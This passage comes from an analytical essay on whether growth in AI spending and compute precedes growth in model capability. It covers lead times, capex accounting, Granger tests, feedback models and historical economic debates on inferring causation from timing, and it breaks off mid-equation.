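These dates are most clearly useful for testing a forecasting model. Whitfill and colleagues propose that time-horizon growth is a fixed multiple of growth in R&D compute. If so, both growth rates should have risen by the same proportion.

Suppose a laboratory's R&D compute had been growing fourfold a year. To match the 40% acceleration in time horizon growth that Epoch AI's fit gives, compute growth would have had to rise to 4^1.4, or about sevenfold a year. METR's doubling time fell from 196 days to 89, which means the time horizon grew 2.2 times as fast, and matching that would take compute growth of about 21-fold a year.

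The data for OpenAI show no change that large. Epoch AI estimates that the company's power capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Growth was no faster in 2025, after the break in the time horizon trend, than in 2024.

These figures cover all of OpenAI's compute, including what it uses to serve customers. Growth in R&D compute could have accelerated if the company had moved chips from customers to research, but it had too few to move. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on serving customers. If it had stopped serving customers the next year and given all that compute to R&D, R&D compute would have grown 5.8-fold instead of fourfold, which is still short of sevenfold. The company could have made that switch only once. A shift from experiments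 to final training runs wouldn't make the figures fit strict proportionality either, because the split between them is fixed in the model.

The proportional model could still hold if OpenAI's compute had grown more slowly before 2024. An increase in growth from about 2.7-fold to fourfold a year would match a 40% acceleration, and two yearly growth rates aren't enough to rule it out. However, it would contradict the steady growth in R&D compute from which Whitfill and colleagues derived their result.

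Another possible defence is that capability lags spending, so the chips that firms bought in the surge of 2023 might have produced better models in 2024. But growth in new chips then slowed sharply, so capability growth should have slowed about a year later. Epoch AI instead found that the best ECI score rose along a straight line from September 2024 to September 2026. Worldwide chip sales are a poor guide to what any one laboratory had, however. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* has compute spending growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, both faster than new chip capacity grew worldwide.

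It therefore seems doubtful that AI progress is strictly proportional to computing power. Compute may still matter a great deal, but each extra unit seems to have produced more progress after laboratories learned to train reasoning models. A forecaster can keep compute as an input if she lets the progress per unit change, but she then needs some way to predict when it will change again.

### Shifting the series by the lead time

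Comparing a spending date directly with a capability date ignores the lead time, which Epoch AI estimated for investments of different sizes:

| What limits the laboratory | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
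| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each figure comes from a handful of cases. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster. A chip factory's new equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and then engineers have to install it and raise the share of usable chips. Projects can also be much faster than usual, as when Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Most of these examples measure only the time to get the hardware, and training and testing a model on it adds more time.

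The lead time between spending and its effect can change whether spending or capability appears to have risen first. Capex bent in September 2023, seven months before the ECI did. This comparison treats September 2023 as the date when firms placed their orders. If the extra money bought chips for existing buildings, its effect should appear half a year later, in March 2024, only a month before the ECI's bend. If the money paid for new data centres, the effect should appear between September 2024 and September 2025, which would mean the ECI turned at least five months before the extra spending could have affected it.

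The half-year shift falls well inside the ECI's 90% interval, and the one-year shift falls just outside it. The time horizon's break in October 2024 fits data centres better. A forecaster who doesn't find out what firms were buying could therefore get the order of events she expects by choosing a row of the table and a measure of capability. Firms also pay for much of their equipment some time after ordering it, so the right shift from recorded capex is shorter than the full lead time.

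A single fixed shift doesn't work for the whole period either, because larger projects have longer lead times. Suppose a laboratory commits $100 million to chips at the start of 2021 and $3 billion to a data centre at the start of 2024. Its commitments grow 30-fold in three years, or about 3.1-fold a year. But if the lead times are six months and 18 months, the results arrive four years apart, and the compute it can use grows only 2.3-fold a year. If capability depended only on compute, its progress would slow while spending was still rising steadily.

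### How accounting moves the dates

Different definitions of capex can give very different growth rates for the same company. In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft's capex rose 30% to $45.2 billion by the company's usual measure, which includes finance leases. Its cash spending on property and equipment more than doubled to $39.4 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's market commentary *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026).

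If the PYMNTS Intelligence figures use Microsoft's cash spending, as their description suggests, replacing it with the broader measure cuts the five firms' combined growth from 118% to about 95%. To avoid mixing the two measures, Epoch AI goes through each firm's filings and adds new finance leases to cash spending throughout. By that measure, the five firms spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, compared with $381 billion in Wachter and Wachter's table.

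A change in how a company accounts for its spending can look like a change in how much it plans to spend. In July 2026 Microsoft started spreading long data-centre leases over 25 years instead of 15, which lowers the capex it reports each year. Its forecast for 2026 fell from $190 billion to $175 billion, though CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* reports that the company's spending plans had not changed. A forecaster who combined the old and new figures without adjusting them would mistake the accounting change for a slowdown in spending.

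Fiscal years cause a smaller error. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so half of what Wachter and Wachter list as its 2024 capex belongs to 2023. Microsoft accounts for about a fifth of that year's total, so the combined spending appears a little over a month too late. Fiscal years can also make projections misleading. Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so the capex peak it expects in fiscal 2027 and 2028 covers a period that began in June 2026.

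Late deliveries, which Microsoft blamed for its lower 2026 forecast, have a similar effect. According to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, the company had forecast capex of $50 billion for the September quarter, which would have meant growth of 43% instead of 30%. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) reports that the delays affected contracts to rent computing power from other firms, and that Microsoft expected spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027. Quarterly data would then show a dip followed by a jump, and a fitted trend line with enough bends would date both, even if Microsoft's demand for computing power had grown steadily.

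Signed commitments are closer than capex to the date when a company decides to spend. Wachter and Wachter report that the leases Microsoft had signed but not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, and by July the company was reporting $329.1 billion. They more than tripled in about a year, far faster than capex grew, and some will not start to appear in reported capex for years.

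## Lagged correlations and tests of prediction

A fitted bend gives a forecaster only one event to compare in each series, but growth in spending and capability also varies from quarter to quarter. If one drives the other with a regular delay, its fast quarters should come a fixed time before the other's. A forecaster can look for this pattern with cross-correlation, which means shifting one series against the other and measuring how closely they match at each shift, or lag. A Granger test checks whether the past of one series improves predictions of the other.

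### Levels and growth rates

In an invented industry, spending leads capability by exactly one quarter. Spending grows by either 10% or 30% a quarter, and over eleven quarters the rates are 10, 30, 30, 30, 10, 30, 10, 10, 30, 30 and 30%. A capability index rises by 3 points in the quarter after 30% growth and by 1 point in the quarter after 10% growth, so in quarters 4 to 10 it gains 3, 3, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 3 points.

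A forecaster who didn't know this could try to recover the lag in two ways. She could correlate the levels, meaning the log of spending and the index itself, or she could correlate the quarterly changes:

| Shift | Correlation of levels | Correlation of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Capability one quarter before spending | 0.97 | −0.17 |
| Same quarter | 0.97 | −0.17 |
| Spending one quarter before capability | 1.00 | 1.00 |
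| Spending two quarters before capability | 0.97 | −0.17 |
| Spending three quarters before capability | 0.98 | −0.17 |

The levels of spending and capability correlate almost perfectly at every lag, even with capability placed first, because both series keep rising. The correlation is slightly stronger at the correct lag, but a little measurement error would hide the difference. The growth rates correlate only at the correct lag.

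The correlation would be much weaker in real growth rates, since capability also depends on new methods and luck. With 31 quarters of data, two unrelated series will show a correlation stronger than about 0.35 at any given lag 5% of the time. If the forecaster checks nine lags, from four quarters in one direction to four in the other, and treats them as independent, there is about a 37% chance that at least one correlation will be that strong by accident.

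Regressing one trending series on another usually produces a close fit and margins of error that look tiny, even if the two are unrelated. Statisticians call this problem with levels spurious regression. For example, the logs of Wachter and Wachter's capex totals for 2023 to 2026 correlate at 0.99 with the age of a child born in 2022. The margins of error are misleading because the usual formulas assume that each observation adds new information, but this quarter's level is mostly last quarter's level again.

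Switching to growth rates removes most of this problem, but it also discards information about any long-run relationship between the levels. Two series are cointegrated when each wanders without limit but some combination of them stays near a fixed value, so that a gap between them tends to close. If the series are cointegrated, a forecaster should add last quarter's gap to her regression on growth rates, but she needs a long series to tell whether they are.

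The closest published work on AI progress and computing power compares their levels. Douglas and Verstyuk report that their equation accounts for 93% of the variation in AI patents and 73% of the variation in an index they built from thousands of machine-learning benchmarks. They fixed the weight on computing power at 0.20 in advance and fitted only the height of each curve, so a close match was not guaranteed. At that weight, output should double about every ten years if computing power doubles every two, and papers and patents grew at roughly that rate.

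The benchmark measures, however, doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing rose, noting that the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue grew from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. They may well be right, but a faster-growing input can restore the fit for any faster-growing output, so the trends alone are weak evidence that computing power is the right input.

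### The Granger test

To run a Granger test, the forecaster estimates two equations. Writing c for the gain in capability in a quarter, s for growth in spending and p for the number of past quarters she includes, they are

c(t) = a + Σ bᵢ × c(t−i) + Σ dᵢ × s(t−i) + error

s(t) = k + Σ fᵢ × s(t−i) + Σ gᵢ × c(t−i) + error,

where each sum runs from i = 1 to p. In the first equation, the null hypothesis is that every d is zero, so past spending adds nothing to a prediction of capability that already uses capability's own past. If she can reject it, spending Granger-causes capability. In the second, the null hypothesis is that every g is zero, and rejecting it means that capability Granger-causes spending. She may reject both, one or neither.

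The terms for each series' own past matter because growth can persist. Suppose capability grows quickly for two years and spending only reacts to it. Spending would then be high before many of the later gains, so it would look like a useful predictor if the equation left out capability's own past.

To test the first null hypothesis, she fits the equation with and without the spending terms and adds up the squared errors each time. Calling the totals R₁ (with) and R₀ (without), and n the number of usable quarters, she calculates

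F = [(R₀ − R₁) / p] / [R₁ / (n − 2p − 1)].

A large F means that the spending terms reduced the error by more than irrelevant terms usually would.

In the invented industry, the spending terms remove all the error in predicting capability, because each percentage point of spending growth adds exactly 0.1 points to the index a quarter later. Past capability gains only reflect earlier spending growth, so they don't improve a prediction of spending that already includes enough quarters of past spending. If the prediction includes too few, capability gains can seem to improve it, but only because they reflect spending in the missing quarters.

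### Thirty-one quarters

There are 31 quarters from the start of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. If a test uses p quarterly lags of each series, the first p quarters serve only as past values, and each equation has 2p + 1 coefficients to estimate. The degrees of freedom are the remaining quarters minus the coefficients, and the fewer there are, the harder it is to tell a real effect from chance. Four lags cover one year and leave 18 degrees of freedom. A data centre can take two years to build, and covering that delay requires eight lags, which leaves 6.

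| | Four lags | Eight lags |
|---|---|---|
| Usable quarters | 27 | 23 |
| Coefficients per equation | 9 | 17 |
| Degrees of freedom | 18 | 6 |
| Average fall in squared error if spending is irrelevant | 18% | 57% |
| Fall needed to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level | 39% | 85% |

With eight lags, random numbers used in place of spending data would on average remove more than half of the remaining error. Actual spending data would have to remove 85% of it for the result to be significant, so the forecaster would probably miss a real effect of moderate size. To have 18 degrees of freedom with eight lags, she would need 43 quarters of data, running through the third quarter of 2029.

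Monthly data wouldn't help much. Companies report capex every quarter, so splitting the figures into months adds rows but no information, and a two-year delay would then require 24 lags instead of eight. A forecaster using quarterly data could estimate fewer coefficients by including only the eighth lag, but she would have to know the delay in advance, and it varies with the size of the project.

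The capability series are also either shorter than 31 quarters or sparse. The ECI starts in December 2021, which leaves 19 quarterly gains up to the third quarter of 2026. A test with four lags of both series would have 6 degrees of freedom. With eight lags, the test would be impossible because there would be 17 coefficients to estimate from 11 usable quarters. METR's time horizon goes back to 2019 but includes only a handful of models in the early years.

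Revisions to the capability data can also change a test's result. METR's larger set of tasks gave noticeably faster growth between the same two models, so a test on the old figures could easily disagree with one on the new figures. The ECI has a milder version of this problem, because a new benchmark result can shift old models' scores.

Saturation causes a different error. Douglas and Verstyuk mention that modern models get a perfect score on MNIST, a test of recognising handwritten digits. Once a score reaches its ceiling, its growth is zero however much anyone spends, and a regression that includes those years will understate the effect of spending. The ECI reduces this error but is revised more.

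Release dates are also irregular. If a laboratory announces a model on 2 October instead of 28 September, the whole gain moves to the next quarter. A quarter without a record-breaking release counts as zero progress, even if researchers improved their unreleased models throughout. In a sample this small, moving two or three releases could change which lag fits best.

No published study appears to have run a Granger test on frontier AI compute and capability. The way some modellers use effective compute also makes such a test difficult. *GATE* treats it as a "sufficient statistic" for capability, meaning that no other information is needed to determine how capable models are. Testing whether effective compute predicts capability would then be close to circular, especially as researchers often infer the algorithmic part of effective compute from model performance. A useful test would need to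 compare capability with physical compute or spending instead.

Forecasters can also measure each link separately, without relying on timing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) does this for one part of the feedback, the effect of better models on AI research. It represents the labour that AI systems supply as C^γ × K, where C is capability, K is the compute that runs the AI researchers and γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. A 1% gain in capability then raises total research effort by γ × S per cent, where S is the share of research spending that goes on running those systems. If γ were 2 and S were 10%, research effort would rise by 0.2%.

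The data for this are poor, and the paper describes the science of AI capabilities as "in its infancy". It cites an estimate by Favaro and Clark that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But that figure reflects the total effect of AI use on productivity, while the equation requires the research effort added by one further gain in capability.

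### Computer imports and equipment investment

A recent Granger test uses two series that both measure spending. The economics blog Econbrowser has followed US computer imports as a possible leading indicator of investment. Its post *The AI Boom* notes that these imports peaked one quarter before investment did in 2000, as the dot-com boom ended. When imports flattened in 2026, the blog asked whether investment would follow.

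Econbrowser's *Does Slowing AI-Related Imports Mean Slowing Investment?* compares growth in imports of computers, accessories and semiconductors with growth in investment in information equipment and software, using official figures up to the second quarter of 2026. It rejects, at the 6% level, the hypothesis that imports don't Granger-cause investment, meaning that a result this strong would turn up about 6% of the time if past imports added nothing to a forecast of investment. It can't reject the hypothesis that investment doesn't Granger-cause imports.

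This is weak evidence of a lead. The usual significance threshold is 5%, and anyone who tests both directions has about a 12% chance of getting at least one result this strong when neither relation exists. The post also finds that imports one quarter earlier don't seem to correlate with investment, and concludes that imports aren't a reliable leading indicator from quarter to quarter. Both findings can be true, because the Granger test accounts for investment's own past values and can combine several lags.

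The import figures are also imperfect. Econbrowser's *AI Related Imports Flattens Out, Investment Decelerates* (2026) warns that adding the inflation-adjusted series together somewhat distorts comparisons over long periods, and it questions the accuracy of the price indices. The total also combines a jump in semiconductor imports with a slight fall in equipment imports. The figure for the last quarter was partly a guess, because the June data were not yet available. From April and May data, Econbrowser had expected imports at an annual rate of about $700 billion. The official first estimate was $730 billion, which suggests that the statisticians had assumed a June figure slightly above May's. A result at the 6% level could change noticeably once the actual June figure is published.

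Even a clear result would be little evidence about AI progress. Much of the imported hardware is the same equipment that companies then count as investment, so the test mostly measures the delay between recording a purchase as an import and recording it as investment.

### Research, patents and investment

Economists have studied a similar question for much longer, using patents as a measure of invention. Schmookler's *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962) compared railroad patents in the United States with railroad investment over about a century. Peaks and troughs in patents generally came one to three years after those in investment, which is consistent with investment leading invention.

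Schmookler did not trust this lag. He had dated patents by when the Patent Office granted them. Before the First World War, that took up to a year, and between the wars it took about two. He had dated investment by when railroads installed equipment, not when they decided to buy it. Correcting for these delays would move both invention and investment earlier, so he claimed only that the two rose and fell together. His charts also used moving averages of five to seven years, which can blur a turning point by as much as the lag itself.

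Schmookler then considered whether each wave of invention might have caused the next wave of investment. Investment peaked in 1911 and patents in 1912. If investment had followed the previous wave of patents, it should have peaked in the 1920s. He concluded that either investment stimulated invention or both responded to the same outside conditions.

Schmookler's 1966 book extended his work to other industries. Scherer's *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982) reports that Schmookler found differences in investment accounted for 85–92% of the variation in related patents across as many as 23 industries. The fit was best when he counted patent applications two years after the investment.

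Scherer repeated the comparison with 245 industries and patents issued in 1976 and 1977. This time investment accounted for only 54% of the variation, and the two-year lag disappeared. With that lag, and allowing for the time from application to grant, investment in 1973 should have fitted best. Instead, investment in 1974 did, which implied no delay between investment and invention. Scherer thought this might be due to chance or to inventors anticipating demand. All the lags he tried gave similar results, probably because industries that invest heavily one year also do so the next. We can therefore learn very little about timing by comparing industries with one another.

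In *Patents and R&D*, Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1984) followed 642 US manufacturing firms through the 1970s. They found a clear link between R&D spending and patent applications in the same year, with 10% more spending going with about 3% more applications. Past R&D spending added little. In a simple Granger test in the other direction, past patents didn't help predict R&D spending.

Firms' R&D budgets changed so smoothly from year to year that the researchers could barely separate one year's effect from another's. Although the sample was large, they judged it uninformative about lags. AI spending that rises steadily every year creates the same problem.

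Their results also show that including too few lags can be misleading. For 346 firms with longer records, they first included R&D from the current year and the three years before. The third year back had the largest effect, with an elasticity of 0.36. When they added two earlier years, that figure fell to 0.06, and the added years had elasticities of 0.16 and 0.17. The first regression had attributed the effects of earlier spending to the oldest year it included. A forecaster who can include only four quarterly lags could make the same mistake and report a one-year lead when the true delays were longer.

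Later researchers reached a different conclusion about direction. *R&D and Patents* used surveys of 460 Dutch firms from 1988 and 1992 and found that patents Granger-caused R&D under every specification the researchers tried. One extra patent was associated with 7.5% more R&D four years later. R&D predicted patents only under a simple Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of patent counts equals their average. The effect disappeared when the researchers relaxed that assumption.

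The strongest result in this literature concerns R&D and capital investment. In *The Interaction Between Capital Investment and R&D in Science-Based Firms*, Lach and Schankerman (1987) studied 191 US firms from 1973 to 1981, using four yearly lags. Nine years of data from one firm would have been too little for this test, but pooling 191 firms gave them more than 700 degrees of freedom. Researchers could pool frontier AI laboratories in the same way, but there are only a few and most don't publish their compute.

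Lach and Schankerman strongly rejected the hypothesis that R&D doesn't Granger-cause investment, with an F-statistic of 11.04. The test in the other direction gave an F of 2.58, significant at the 5% level but not at 1%. Because almost any small effect becomes significant in a large sample, they used a stricter threshold of about 7.8 and treated the effect of investment on R&D as absent. Leaving it out raised the unexplained variation in R&D by only 1.1%. The abstract of the journal version, *Dynamics of R&D and Investment in the Scientific Sector* (1989), states without qualification that investment does not Granger-cause R&D.

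Their preferred explanation is that firms build new plant after research succeeds. An AI laboratory that orders chips once a new method works would produce the same pattern. But they had no direct measure of research success, and they warned that feedback might take longer than their data could detect. *An Extended Accelerator Model of R&D and Physical Investment*, by Mairesse and Siu, used a similar method and found no strong feedback between R&D and investment.

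Lach and Schankerman also split the movements in investment into a part shared with R&D and a part specific to investment. The shared part, a slow and lasting influence, accounted for 91% of the variation in the level of investment, while the specific part accounted for 93% of the variation in its growth rate. If AI spending and capability behave similarly, a test on quarterly growth rates would mostly pick up short-lived disturbances such as late deliveries, and could miss the long-run relation that a forecaster looking several years ahead needs most.

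## Why order in time does not settle the cause

Quite different causal links can produce the same timing of rises in spending, compute and capability. Better data would solve many of the problems with lagged correlations, but even a forecaster with exact monthly records of all three for every laboratory, including its unreleased models, might not know what would happen to capability if spending fell.

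### Steady growth hides the lag

Suppose that spending doubles every year, from $1 billion to $2, $4, $8 and $16 billion, while the time horizon of the best model goes from 3 hours to 6, 12, 24 and 48. At least four explanations fit every figure. One forecaster thinks that each billion dollars buys 3 hours of time horizon in the same year, another that it buys 6 hours a year later, and a third that it buys 12 hours two years later. A sceptic thinks that capability comes first, and that firms spend two-thirds of a billion dollars for every hour of the previous year's time horizon.

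The reason is a property of exponential growth. If K(t) = K₀ × e^(gt), then

K(t − L) = e^(−gL) × K(t).

Delaying the series by L years multiplies it by a constant. A forecaster who knew from another source how much capability a dollar buys could work out the lag from that constant, but she usually has to estimate both from the same data. The ECI has a similar problem, because delaying a series that rises by a steady number of points a year only subtracts a constant.

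The four forecasters would disagree as soon as growth changed. If spending stayed at $16 billion, the time horizon would level off at 48 hours with no lag, 96 hours with a one-year lag and 192 hours with a two-year lag. The sceptic would expect it to keep doubling. Only departures from steady growth provide evidence about which comes first, so the smoother the trends are, the less evidence there is.

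Whitfill and colleagues, for example, used steady trends for OpenAI's R&D compute and time horizon. A lag of any length between the two would fit these trends equally well and leave the ratio of their growth rates unchanged, but it would affect the forecast. With a one-year lag, the time horizon would keep growing at the old rate until about 2029, a year after the projected slowdown in compute. If its growth rate then halved, distant milestones would arrive a year earlier than with no lag.

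### Three models with the same history

Feedback creates a harder problem, because the data may not show which causal links exist. Let K be spending and C be capability, both equal to 1 at the start, and let K′ and C′ be their rates of increase per year. In a simple spending-led model, spending drives its own growth and that of capability (K′ = K, C′ = K). In a capability-led model, capability drives its own growth and that of spending (C′ = C, K′ = C). In a mutual model, each drives the other (K′ = C, C′ = K). All three models produce the same history, with K and C both equal to e^t after t years. A regression can't tell the models apart, because past spending and past capability are the same numbers.

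The models differ once someone intervenes. Suppose a regulator freezes spending at 1 for two years. In the spending-led and mutual models, capability then gains 1 a year and reaches 3. In the capability-led model it carries on to e², or about 7.4. Freezing capability instead gives a different pattern:

| Model | Equations | C after two years with K frozen | K after two years with C frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
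| Spending-led | K′ = K, C′ = K | 3 | 7.4 |
| Capability-led | C′ = C, K′ = C | 7.4 | 3 |
| Mutual | K′ = C, C′ = K | 3 | 3 |

A freeze on spending alone can't distinguish the spending-led model from the mutual one, and a freeze on capability alone can't distinguish the capability-led model from the mutual one. Telling all three apart during those two years takes both interventions.

One freeze could be enough to tell the models apart if the forecaster also watched the recovery. When the regulator lifts the freeze on spending, K is at 1 and C is at 3 in both the spending-led and mutual models. Two years later, K is at 7.4 in the spending-led model and 14.6 in the mutual one, where the higher level of capability raises spending. The freeze has put the two series out of step, and how they recover depends on how they affect each other. In practice, firms might also be catching up on delayed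 orders, which would make a spending-led recovery look like a mutual one.

Feedback can also hide a strong influence completely. Hoover (2006), in *Causality in Economics and Econometrics*, gives the example of a ship in heavy seas. If the helmsman moves the rudder to cancel the effect of each wave, the ship sails straight, and the rudder's position doesn't predict the ship's course even though the rudder steers it.

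A laboratory could adjust its compute to keep progress steady. Suppose it wants to gain 3 points on a capability index every quarter. When new methods contribute 2 points, it buys enough compute to add 1, and when they contribute only 1, it buys enough to add 2. Compute then varies from quarter to quarter while progress stays constant, so a Granger test would not detect any effect of compute on progress, even though progress would fall by between a third and two-thirds without the added compute.

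Economists have studied this possibility in monetary policy. *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy* gives examples in which the money supply steadies output even though its past values don't help predict output. Clive Granger, who devised the test, objected that the examples were unrealistic. The reply, *Granger Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness*, allows for governments that control their instruments imperfectly, have different information from the public and use a flawed model of the economy. It still concludes that the tests are uninformative about whether a policy works.

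### Spending on capability that doesn't exist yet

Spending can rise before AI capability does because investors expect better technology, as in the models of Wachter and Wachter and *GATE*. If developers also need the new chips to train the AI model that investors expect, then expected progress leads to spending, which in turn helps produce that progress.

Share prices show how expectations can make a test of prediction misleading. Suppose a firm pays a dividend of either $1 or $2 each year, at random, and investors learn the amount a year ahead. The share price rises whenever they learn that a $2 dividend is coming. Past prices therefore predict dividends perfectly, while past dividends don't help to predict prices. Prices Granger-cause dividends, but buying shares to push up the price wouldn't change the dividend.

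Campbell and Shiller (1988), in *Interpreting Cointegrated Models*, distinguish causing from forecasting by what an intervention would do. If one variable causes another, changing the behaviour of the first changes the second. But if the first only forecasts the second, as share prices may forecast dividends, it is the first that changes when the behaviour of the second is changed. Prices help to predict dividends only when investors know something that past dividends don't reveal. AI investors may well have such information, because a laboratory can show its funders a model that it hasn't released.

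Evidence of a long-run relation has the same weakness. When a gap between two series tends to close, economists often conclude that one variable is slowly adjusting to the other. Marsh and Merton had earlier read share data as evidence that managers adjust dividends gradually. Campbell and Shiller simulated dividends that wandered at random, and share prices that forecast those dividends with some noise added. They got very similar results, even though no managers were adjusting dividends in the simulation. Even a long series showing that AI spending and capability never drift far apart wouldn't show which one follows the other.

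Slow construction probably lengthens the time between spending and the progress that follows it. In Wachter and Wachter's basic model, firms can add as much capital as they like at once, so they only need to consider the chance of a breakthrough in the coming year. When the model includes extra costs for rapid expansion, current investment also depends on beliefs about later years. AI firms have a similar reason to invest well before the progress they expect, because data centres take years to build.

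### Money and income

Economists argued at length about leads and lags in the 1960s, when Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz studied a century of American money and business cycles. According to HET Website's *The Money-Income Causality Debate*, they found that the money supply expanded or contracted before income did in each episode they traced. Many readers took this as evidence that money drives the economy.

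*Money and Income* (Tobin, 1969) tested that inference with two models. Its subtitle, "Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc?", is the Latin name for the fallacy "after this, therefore because of this". In one model, money drives the business cycle, as Friedman believed. In the other, which Tobin called ultra-Keynesian, money has no effect on anything. Tobin worked out which series would turn first in each model.

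The timing of changes in money and income looked more like evidence that money caused income in the model where money had no effect than in the model where it did. The timing in the no-effect model also matched the pattern that Friedman and Schwartz had reported, while the timing in Friedman's own theory did not. Tobin told a conference in 1969 that timing evidence "is no evidence about causation whatsoever". By Tobin's account, Friedman replied that he knew better than to think otherwise, and Tobin answered that the many pages about timing were then irrelevant detail.

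Comparing the growth of one series with the level of another can easily make the first seem to lead the second when it doesn't. If money and income rise and fall exactly together in a four-year cycle, the growth of money peaks a year before the level of income does. A chart of capex growth beside the level of a capability score could mislead in the same way.

Tobin also argued that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had supplied money as the economy demanded it. If so, the close relation between money and income largely reflected the bank's response to business conditions, and it could not prove that money drove income. He suggested that the monetarists might one day persuade the authorities to run a "controlled experiment", setting the money supply independently. His evidence refutes the claim that a lead proves causation, but it doesn't show that money had no effect. Similarly, a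 forecaster can accept Tobin's argument and still believe that compute matters a great deal.

### A new method that moves both

Spending and capability can also rise one after the other because a new training method raised both. A laboratory that discovers such a method in January might order more chips in March and release a much better model in September. If it trained that model on chips it already owned, the new chips contributed nothing to the model, even though spending rose six months before capability did.

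Sørensen (2005), in *Granger Causality*, warns that two variables will show this kind of relation whenever they respond at different speeds to a factor left out of the model. He sees no remedy except an experiment. But a forecaster who can measure that factor can hold it constant, and if it explains the whole relation, spending and capability will no longer be correlated.

In 1972 the economist Christopher Sims found that money Granger-caused output but not the reverse. The result disappeared when he later added interest rates to the test. Leaving out training methods could distort a test on AI just as badly, but they are hard to include because laboratories keep many of them secret. Using estimates inferred from model performance would make the test close to circular, as it does with effective compute.

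Funding is another common cause, because the same money pays for chips and researchers. Whitfill and colleagues consider it plausible that one investment process drives both compute and hiring. If so, some of the progress that seems to come from compute may have come from the researchers laboratories hired at the same time.

### How yearly data lose the order

Annual totals can hide the order of events even when the underlying records are perfect. Suppose a firm spends $10 billion a quarter through June 2024 and $20 billion a quarter after that, and a capability index jumps from 100 to 120 at some point in 2024.

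| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, $ billion | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Index at end of year | 100 | 120 | 120 |

These totals are the same whether the index jumps in May, before spending rises, or in September, after it. In both cases, capability appears to have come first, because the index has finished rising by the end of 2024 while annual spending is still growing in 2025.

One problem is that the two rows measure different kinds of thing. The survey *Beauty and Ugliness of Aggregation over Time* distinguishes flows from stocks. Statisticians add up or average flows, such as a year's investment, but record stocks at particular moments. A yearly capex total covers twelve months, with its midpoint around the end of June, while a year-end capability score is a reading from December.

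Aggregating data over longer periods can reverse the result of a Granger test. Giles (2014) tested whether crude oil prices lead petrol prices or the other way round. With daily data, he found that crude oil leads petrol, as expected. When he aggregated the same data, the test suggested that petrol leads crude oil, which he considered unlikely.

Using theory and simulations, Gulasekaran found that results tend to be most misleading when the period of the data is only slightly longer than the true lag. Yearly capex data therefore risk misleading anyone studying chips that reach laboratories in half a year and go into models a few months later. When the periods are much longer than the lag, most of the relation appears as a correlation within the same period, which does not show which came first.

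Two methods partly address the problem of infrequent data. Ghysels, Hill and Motegi, in *Testing for Granger Causality with Mixed Frequency Data*, developed tests that use each series at its own frequency, and found that they recover causal relations better than tests on data cut down to the lowest frequency. A forecaster could use such tests to combine quarterly capex with monthly capability scores. *Granger causality and the sampling of economic processes* recommends building a model in continuous time and deriving from it what the yearly or quarterly figures should look like. If companies publish only a quarterly total, neither method can recover the month in which spending rose, and a continuous-time model relies on further assumptions to fill the gap.

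### What each forecast needs

A forecaster who expects present conditions to continue doesn't need to know the direction of causation. The three models of feedback give the same forecast as long as nobody intervenes, and she could make that forecast by extending the capability trend, without looking at spending. But present conditions will continue only if funders keep responding to new AI models as they have until now, suppliers keep delivering, and laboratories keep finding new methods at the usual rate.

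A leading indicator needs a stable relation to what it predicts, but it doesn't need to cause it. Share prices can be a good guide to dividends, and the leases Microsoft signs can be a good guide to its later capex. A forecaster can check such an indicator by testing it on quarters she left out when fitting it. But its past success doesn't show what will happen if someone changes the indicator in order to change the outcome. In Tobin's deliberately ridiculous example, shoe sales have closely tracked national output, so someone proposes growing the economy by 4% a year by making 4% more shoes.

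Forecasts about a funding crash, a ban on chip exports or a pause in training need evidence from interventions, because each of these events may break the past relation between compute and capability. The evidence needed also differs by event. A funding crash would probably reduce both chips and hiring, while a chip ban would leave most researchers in place. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers, the same slowdown in compute slows progress slightly more if hiring slows too. The historical relation comes from years when laboratories were adding both chips and researchers, so it's a better guide to the crash than to the ban.

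A pause in training raises the opposite question, of how spending responds when capability stops improving. The answer affects how far behind capability would be after the pause. Suppose a regulator freezes capability for two years in the three models and then lets it grow again. After another two years, it would have reached 54.6 if there had been no pause:

| Model | C two years after the pause | Remaining delay |
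|---|---|---|
| Spending-led | 48.2 | About 6 weeks |
| Mutual | 14.6 | About 16 months |
| Capability-led | 7.4 | 2 years |

In the spending-led model, firms keep buying hardware during the pause and catch up almost completely once it ends. In the capability-led model, hardware doesn't help, so firms never make up the lost time. The equations are much too simple to predict the effect of a real pause, but a forecaster who ignores this difference could be wrong by almost the full length of the pause.

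### Can irregular growth reveal the direction?

Real growth is never perfectly steady, so someone could reply that its irregularities should reveal which variable drives the other. Hoover explains why ordinary irregularities aren't enough, and what kind would be. Let S and C now be the amounts by which growth in spending and growth in capability differ from their averages in the same period. If spending drives capability, a simple model is

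C = θ × S + e,

where θ is the strength of the effect and e stands for everything else that moves capability. The opposite model is

S = δ × C + w,

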